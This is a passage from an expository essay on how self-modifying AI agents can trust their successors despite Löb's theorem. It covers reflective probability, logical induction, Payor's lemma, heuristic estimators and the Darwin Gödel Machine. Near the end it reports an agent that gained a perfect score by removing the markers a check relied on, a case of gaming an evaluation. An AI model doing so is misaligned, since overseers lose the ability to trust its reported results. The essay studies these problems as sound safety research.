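Yudkowsky tests the principle on the sentence L, "the probability of L is less than 0.3".

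- If P(L) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that it is below 0.3. This is what L states, so P(L) would be 1.
- If P(L) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that, and so certain that L is false. P(L) would be 0.
- So P(L) is exactly 0.3.

For any positive distance, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(L) lies within that distance of 0.3. It gives probability 0.3 to "P(L) is slightly below 0.3" and 0.7 to "P(L) is not below 0.3". If it assigned probability 1 to the exact value, it would also assign probability 1 to L being false, so P(L) would be 0, contradicting the value of 0.3. The small error keeps the system consistent. From outside, we can see that P(L) is exactly 0.3 and that L is therefore false, while the system still gives L probability 0.3.

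The principle is true of the system, but the argument about line 7 shows that the system cannot prove it if it can also prove the laws of probability. Demski notes that the 2013 paper covers the system's information about the values of its probabilities, but not about the rules they obey.

A fixed-point theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist. Each possible assignment of probabilities is matched with the collection of assignments that give probability 1 to everything the principle then requires to be certain. By the theorem, some assignment belongs to its own collection, and so satisfies the principle. A reader noticed that the first draft stated the result only for sentences that do not contain P, for which an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would do. The proof already covered sentences like L, and the team corrected the statement.

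The proof gives no method for calculating these probabilities, and none can exist. The assignment gives every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, so a program that could approximate it to within one third could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

Such probabilities also don't settle what an agent should do. In an example by one of Yudkowsky's readers, an agent can take a sure 5 dollars or a gamble that pays 10 dollars unless a sentence G is true. G states that its own probability is below 0.1, so P(G) is 0.1 and the gamble is worth about 9 dollars. But an assignment that satisfies the principle can assign probability 1 to the agent taking the 5 dollars and still make G likely conditional on the agent gambling. The agent then takes the 5 dollars, as predicted, and since it never gambles, nothing corrects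 its estimate. Yudkowsky wrote that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle, and that doing so would require computable probabilities and a worked example of an agent that modifies itself.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that a computer could in principle run. A slow process lists theorems of S, and each day the algorithm revises the probabilities it assigns to sentences. The probability of A serves as the price of a share that pays one dollar if A is true. The sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm simulates many traders and sets prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing.

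If f is a computable function, the probability that a logical inductor over PA gives on day n to "no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability for Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA is consistent with both Con(PA) and its negation. A program that assumed every system consistent until someone refuted it would also come to accept these bounded statements. But if an efficient program lists inconsistent systems, a logical inductor learns to give each one a low probability of being consistent by the day it appears on the list, even if the shortest contradiction is very long.

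It can also make estimates about its own future estimates. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be sentences that an efficient program lists, let p be a probability, and let f(n) be a day after day n. Let w be a weight that depends on the probability of Aₙ on day f(n). It is 0 if that probability is p or less and 1 if it is clearly above p, and it rises continuously in between. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expected value on day n, and [Aₙ] for the number that is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues then states that

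Eₙ([Aₙ] × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w) − εₙ,

where the error εₙ approaches 0 as n grows. Roughly, if we ask the inductor today how probable Aₙ is, given that it will later give Aₙ a probability above p, its answer is at least p. For example, let p be 0.95, and suppose the inductor sees a 50% chance that it will clearly pass this level. It then gives a probability of at least about 0.475 to passing the level and being right.

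The theorem would fail if w jumped from 0 to 1. For example, let Aₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), this sentence will have a probability below 0.5". If the sentence has a probability of 0.5 or more on that day, it is false, so the inductor should not trust its later self in that case. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the theorem as giving the inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. The error in the reflection principle has the same purpose.

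#### Using the theorem to choose a successor

Suppose the reactor agent can fix a valve setting today or let its inductor run until day f(n) and then follow the inductor's estimates. Another theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues shows that, in the cases where the inductor will later rate a setting highly, its estimate today of that setting's value matches the estimate it expects to make later. We can add these estimates over a finite list of settings if the final choice varies continuously with the later estimates. The inductor then expects its later choice to be at least about as good as any setting it could fix today, even though it doesn't yet know which setting it will choose. The agent that relied on proofs could not approve a choice it had not yet worked out.

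This is real progress on the Löbian obstacle, but it covers only the inductor's own later estimates. If the agent builds a different program, it needs another way to check whether that program's estimates are as good as its own would have been. The agent also has to weigh waiting against acting now, and Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their algorithm does not make decisions.

A more serious difficulty is that the guarantee holds only in the limit. The error εₙ approaches 0, but the known bounds on how quickly it does so are poor. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices arbitrarily on finitely many days, so its definition guarantees nothing about the particular day on which the agent builds its successor. The theorem also guarantees little about rare events, and a reactor's designers care most about rare failures. If the inductor assigns a probability of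 only one in a million to coming to believe Aₙ, both sides of the inequality are close to 0, and even a small εₙ allows that belief to be worthless.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

If Löb's theorem fails for probable beliefs, so does the argument that two FairBots cooperate. Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, explains the failure by reading □(□A → A) as trust in one's belief about A. By Löb's theorem, this is equivalent to □A, so a system trusts its belief about A only if it believes A. But a forecaster can trust her estimate of tomorrow's chance of snow even if that estimate is 1%.

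Demski adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile even between agents that use proofs. If one agent reasons in PA and the other in PA with an added consistency axiom, they may fail to cooperate because of this difference, even if each considers both systems almost certainly sound.

Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, avoids these problems. It states that if S proves □(□A → A) → A, then S proves A. Demski showed in 2023 that the lemma also holds if we replace □A with Bel(A), which means that A has a probability above some fixed level below 1.

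| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → (Bel(A) → A) | propositional logic |
| 2 | Bel(A) → Bel(Bel(A) → A) | by line 1, "Bel(A) → A" is at least as probable as A |
| 3 | Bel(Bel(A) → A) → A | the assumption of the lemma |
| 4 | Bel(A) → A | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Bel(Bel(A) → A) | line 4 is a theorem, so it has probability 1 |
| 6 | A | lines 5 and 3 |

The proof does not use the diagonal lemma or D3. It also does not use the full form of D2, which reduced 0.99 to 0.98, because line 2 relies only on the fact that a consequence of A is at least as probable as A.

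Andrew Critch suggested a way for a group to cooperate using Payor's lemma. Let A be "everyone cooperates". Each member cooperates if it believes that a general belief in A would lead everyone to cooperate. If the members know each other's programs, they can prove line 3, and A follows. As with FairBot, the agents make the assumption true by acting on it. But acting on a belief cannot make PA sound or a valve setting safe, so the lemma helps agents cooperate without justifying their trust in their own reasoning. A reader of Demski's 2025 post pointed out that an agent that brings about whatever it believes will happen will also bring about the disasters it expects, so it should follow such a policy only for outcomes it wants.

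How far the probabilistic version reaches is also an open question. Demski's two axioms are trivially consistent, since assigning every sentence probability 1 satisfies them, but he did not prove that they stay consistent when we add the other laws of probability. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, restates the proof using Christiano's reflection principle. In 2025 Demski still had no general decision procedure based on the lemma for agents that reason with probabilities.

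### Arguments that can be overturned

Mathematicians often estimate what they cannot prove. By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N, and so infinitely many overall. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, until we notice that one number in each pair is even. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) asks for a program that reasons this way. Given a statement and a set of arguments, this heuristic estimator would return a best guess and revise it given further arguments.

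Christiano and colleagues suggest that such an estimator might be able to trust itself. If it received an argument that some other argument for A exists, it could raise its estimate for A without seeing that other argument. This resembles the elimination rule, but the estimator would not have to give a high probability to the implication "if there is a good argument for A, then A". They therefore think that Löb's theorem does not seem to apply.

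If they are right, an estimator that accepted the axioms of the set theory ZFC might conclude that ZFC is almost certainly consistent. ZFC proves that, for every finite set of its axioms, there is a ZFC proof that the set is consistent. The estimator would treat the existence of each proof as a reason to believe its conclusion, and infer that each finite set is almost certainly consistent. There are only countably many finite sets of axioms, so it could combine these conclusions into one about the whole of ZFC. PA and ZFC cannot take this step by proof, as the earlier examples of finite parts showed.

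This is a conjecture about a program that nobody has built, and Christiano and colleagues call this part of their paper speculation. They know of no estimator that has even the six basic properties they list, such as not changing an estimate in response to irrelevant arguments.

We also have reason to doubt the suggested rule, because a heuristic argument, unlike a valid proof, can be sound as far as it goes and still mislead, as the argument about x and x + 1 does. Many false statements may have some argument in their favour, so the existence of an argument for A is weak evidence unless we know how it was found and what arguments there are against A. An estimator that trusted itself safely would have to take this into account. Until someone describes such an estimator in detail, we cannot check whether a version of Löb's argument applies to it.

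### Proofs of benefit and tests of performance

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. It makes a change only after proving that doing so now has a higher expected value than continuing to search for a better one. Since the new version may rewrite itself too, such a proof often has to cover later changes that the machine has not yet evaluated. If the machine can prove only that the new version will prove each later change beneficial, the Löbian obstacle arises again.

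*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies records of its own failed attempts, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a new agent.
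3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents matters because a later change may build on one of them. Over 80 cycles, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The language model stayed the same, and the changes to the agents included better tools for editing files and a step that compared several attempted solutions.

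No agent had to prove anything about its successor, so Löb's theorem did not limit these changes. Testing also covers things that a Gödel machine's axioms might describe wrongly, such as the behaviour of the actual hardware, compiler and language model. The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% is much too large to be chance and is good evidence that the best agent would do better than the first on similar tasks.

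The evidence weakens as the later tasks differ more from the tested ones. It is also weak at ruling out rare failures, because an agent with an independent 1% chance of failing each task has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks in a test. Small risks accumulate over a long line of successors. If each replacement has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the test misses, the chance of at least one such fault in 100 replacements is about 63%.

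Selecting agents by their scores can also favor agents that score well without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues observed this in an experiment meant to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on. A proof can have a similar fault if its axioms state the goal badly, but given the right axioms, it covers every case, including those that nobody thought to test. Milawa's replacement checkers have this kind of guarantee.

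Designers can combine the two methods by requiring a proof of some limited property, for example that a new agent's code never writes to the memory that controls the emergency shutdown, and then using tests to choose among the agents that qualify. Such a proof concerns the code directly and does not require S to prove its own soundness. But designers would still have to predict from the agent's performance so far whether it will run the reactor well.
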